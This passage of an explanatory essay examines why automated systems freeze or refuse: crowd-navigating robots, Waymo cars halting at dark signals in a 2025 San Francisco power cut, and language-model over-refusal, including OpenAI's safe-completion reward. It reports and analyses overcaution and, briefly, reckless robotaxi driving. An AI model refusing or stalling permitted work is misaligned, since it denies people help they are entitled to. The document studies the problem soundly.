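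Under a published reward function, a small change in one number switches the best policy between driving and standing still. This calculation covers only the best policy, and the real training also involved imitating other drivers, so we can't tell from it whether the trained car would have stopped.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

Robots that plan their movements can also get stuck because they model people incorrectly. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the *freezing robot problem*. When a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, even though there is usually a path it could have taken.

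The obvious explanation is uncertainty. A robot that can't predict where people will walk has to treat a large area around each of them as dangerous. Many researchers therefore tried to improve the predictions. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that a robot with perfect predictions can still freeze:

1. The planner picks the path with the lowest expected cost, which is the length of the path plus penalties for collisions.
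2. Suppose it knows exactly where everyone else will walk, and treats those routes as fixed.
3. Each extra person takes up more of the floor and frees none of it, so the cost of the best path can only stay the same or rise.
4. In a dense enough crowd, no free path remains. Adding uncertainty spreads each person over a larger area, which makes the problem worse.

The mistake is in the second step, because people make room for each other. If three people walk towards the robot side by side, they will often move apart to let it through, but the planner treats them as a moving wall.

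To compare this mistake with a wrong penalty, suppose the robot gains 1 unit of utility by crossing a room and loses 10 in a collision, so it goes ahead if the risk of a collision is below 10%. Suppose also that each person near its path adds an independent 2% risk if nobody steps aside.

| What the planner assumes | Cost of a collision | Number of people at which the robot freezes |
|---|---|---|
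| Nobody steps aside | 10 | 6 |
| Nobody steps aside | 5 | 12 |
| Nine in ten people step aside | 10 | 53 |

Halving the penalty doubles the size of the crowd the robot can handle, but also makes it accept twice the risk when people don't move. Correcting the assumption about people helps much more and doesn't require changing the penalty.

Trautman's solution is to predict the robot's and people's movements together, with everyone helping to avoid collisions. He rejects the simpler assumption that people will always give way, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. If someone doesn't make room, new observations gradually correct the prediction and the robot goes around them.

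Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At close to one person per square metre, the most advanced version of his planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot trying to make way for people hit a wall. Excessive caution about the crowd therefore made the robot more dangerous as well as less useful.

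The freezing robot supports the idea that planners can switch abruptly to inaction, although a change in the crowd triggers the switch. It gives little support to the idea that a rigid goal causes the freezing, because a robot that was unsure how bad a collision would be could still freeze in the same crowd if it assumed that nobody would step aside.

### Robotaxis that stop in traffic

The best-documented recent case of cautious robotaxis occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses and turned off many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) describes videos of driverless cars from Waymo, an Alphabet company, stopping abruptly at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights flashing. Some stopped in the middle of the junction, and drivers had to swerve around them.

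Waymo explained three days later, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asks for confirmation before choosing what to do. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers while traffic built up around them. Waymo says it introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new. It responded to the backlog by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross "more decisively".

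Being able to ask a person made the uncertain robot in the vase example less cautious, but in San Francisco, asking was part of the reason the cars stood still. Asking helps only if the answer is worth more than the delay, and for a fleet, the delay depends on how many cars are asking at once.

Suppose Waymo's staff could answer 100 requests a minute. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average delay is 1/(100 − r) minutes, where r is the number of requests per minute:

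| Requests per minute | Average delay |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 seconds |
| 90 | 6 seconds |
| 99 | 1 minute |
| 110 | grows for as long as the rush lasts |

After an hour at 110 requests a minute, 600 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take six minutes to reach the front of the queue. A small increase in requests can therefore bring a fleet to a halt even if the cars' goals stay the same. For this reason, checks that worked in smaller power cuts could fail in a large one.

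Losing contact with staff is another risk. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake or fire. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. They may need to be freed in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

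The power cut is reasonable evidence that cautious procedures can leave vehicles stranded, but it is weak evidence about utility functions, because treating a dark traffic light as a four-way stop is a rule and Waymo has not explained how its software weighs a delay against the risk of a crash. We also don't know how many cars were stranded, so we can't compare that number with the 7,000 successful crossings.

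In other incidents, cars failed to act when they should have, but the reports don't establish that excessive caution was the reason. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that police or firefighters had to move stuck Waymo cars on at least six occasions. In one, a car could not get past slow traffic near a motorway fire, even with remote help, and a highway patrol officer drove it away about 30 minutes after the call. At a hearing in San Francisco on 2 March 2026, the head of the city's emergency management department complained that emergency workers were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance.

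FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* describes cars that repeatedly got stuck while turning right at one junction in March 2026, and the cause is also unknown. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars stood still in San Francisco until some ran out of battery. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* attributes this to crowds, heavy traffic and road closures, so even a bold driver would probably have been stuck.

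Stopping can also put a car in a worse place. On 7 March 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped between the barrier of a railway crossing and the tracks. According to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*, Waymo said that the lights had only just started flashing, and that braking hard enough to stop before the barrier risked a rear-end collision. The car stopped more than 2.5 metres from the tracks, and the train passed safely.

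Waymo's cars are also sometimes not cautious enough. SlashGear mentions a CNN investigation from June 2026 that found reports of Waymo cars running red lights and coming too close to pedestrians. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a recall over how the cars behaved around closed freeway lanes and at junctions where people direct traffic. In one incident, a car tried to drive past a moving police roadblock.

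Human supervision does not guarantee caution either. Blasting News reports that a remote worker told a Waymo car to continue past a school bus with its warning lights flashing. Overall, the incidents don't show that robotaxis err towards inaction more often than recklessness.

### Language models that refuse harmless requests

Refusing to answer is a language model's closest equivalent to standing still. *Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. Two public tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, measure how often a model declines harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In a typical XSTest prompt, the user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. OR-Bench has a much larger set of prompts, written with the help of language models.

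Both tests mix harmful prompts with harmless ones, so a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything or by refusing everything.

A simple model shows how a penalty could cause over-refusal. Suppose a useful answer to a harmless request is worth 1, an answer that helps someone do harm costs C, and a refusal is worth 0. If the language model thinks there is a probability x that the request is harmful, answering is worth (1 − x) − x × C. It should therefore answer if

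x < 1/(1 + C)

At C = 9, it should answer requests with a risk below 10%. At C = 10, the limit falls to 9.1%, so it switches from answering a request with a 9.5% risk to refusing it.

The refusal rate over many requests may change much less suddenly. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmless prompts, and the model's risk estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 20%. Raising C from 9 to 10 increases refusals from 500 to about 545. If the model instead estimated the risk at 9.5% for every prompt, refusals would jump from zero to 1,000. So the effect of a small change in C depends on how many requests are close to the limit, as Xu's theorem about near-ties also implies.

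Real language models may not be maximising utility. Training with rewards makes some replies more likely than others, but nobody has shown that the resulting model calculates expected utilities. It may instead have learned to associate certain words with refusing.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example in which wording matters more than content. They gave the o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem, but refused to give any help with the one that began by asking how to light the material.

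A small change in the input switched the model between helping fully and refusing, though its goal and training stayed the same. Either response could be wrong, since the full answer might help someone cause harm and the refusal might turn away a fireworks technician. Yuan and colleagues blame training that teaches a model when to refuse instead of what makes an answer unsafe.

### Replacing refusals with safe completions

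OpenAI changed this training for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. The older method rewarded the model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. The new one, *safe completion*, scores the reply itself. One grader gives it a safety score s from 0 to 1, with 0 for a serious violation of OpenAI's policy. Another gives it a helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

A reply can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. Suppose the graders score four replies to a request that could be innocent or dangerous:

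| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| General guidance without the risky details | 0.6 | 1 | **0.60** |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Refusal with nothing else | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

Under the old method, the shortest refusal would get full reward if refusing counted as correct. Under the new one, it earns almost nothing.

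The formula also has no penalty weight to set how much safety counts against helpfulness, which is the number that causes trouble in the vase example. Multiplying either score by a constant doesn't change which reply is best. There are still thresholds, so if the safety score of the full answer rose from 0.59 to 0.61, the best reply would switch from general guidance to full details. But both replies are useful, much as the vase robot with a slower, safer route could become more careful and still make its deliveries.

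Multiplying the scores has a possible drawback, because the reward can't fall below zero. Suppose the model is unsure whether the grader will give the full answer a safety score of 1 or 0. General guidance always earns 0.6, so the full answer earns more on average if the chance of a 1 is above 60%. If a serious violation instead earned −9, the chance would have to be above 96%. Like a cap on how bad any outcome can be, limiting the loss reduces timidity but can encourage risk-taking.

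The published results don't show a general increase in risk-taking. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They trained one to refuse and the other to give safe completions, and kept the rest of the training the same. They then tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with unclear intent and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Among the malicious requests, it did slightly worse on those about wrongdoing, which the researchers think reflects less serious violations.

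Human reviewers judged replies from the same pair of models to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The researchers ran a second comparison between o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many other ways too:

| | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
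| GPT-5 (safe completion) | 90% | 56% |

When the models gave unsafe replies, GPT-5's tended to be less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, automated graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results suggest that a model can become more helpful without becoming less safe if it has useful options between full compliance and refusal. They provide less evidence about over-refusal. Automated graders scored the helpfulness of safe replies from 1 to 4, and in the controlled comparison helpfulness improved slightly for harmless requests but by more than one point for malicious ones. A bare refusal scores 1 by definition, so much of the improvement on malicious requests probably comes from politer and more informative refusals.

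The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the reward formula, because the safe-completion version learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning began. OpenAI researchers ran the study, and most of the results rely on a language model's judgments, although human reviewers broadly agreed with them.

Like Xu's experiment, this comparison doesn't change a single safety weight in small steps, so it can't show whether a model would suddenly switch to refusing.

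Designers can also let training adjust the penalty weight. Yuan and colleagues mention Safe RLHF, which treats safety as a limit on a separate cost score. With such a limit, training raises the weight while the model's cost score is over the limit and lowers it while the score is under. The designer then has to choose the limit instead of guessing the weight. If no useful answer can meet the limit, the weight will keep rising until the model refuses.
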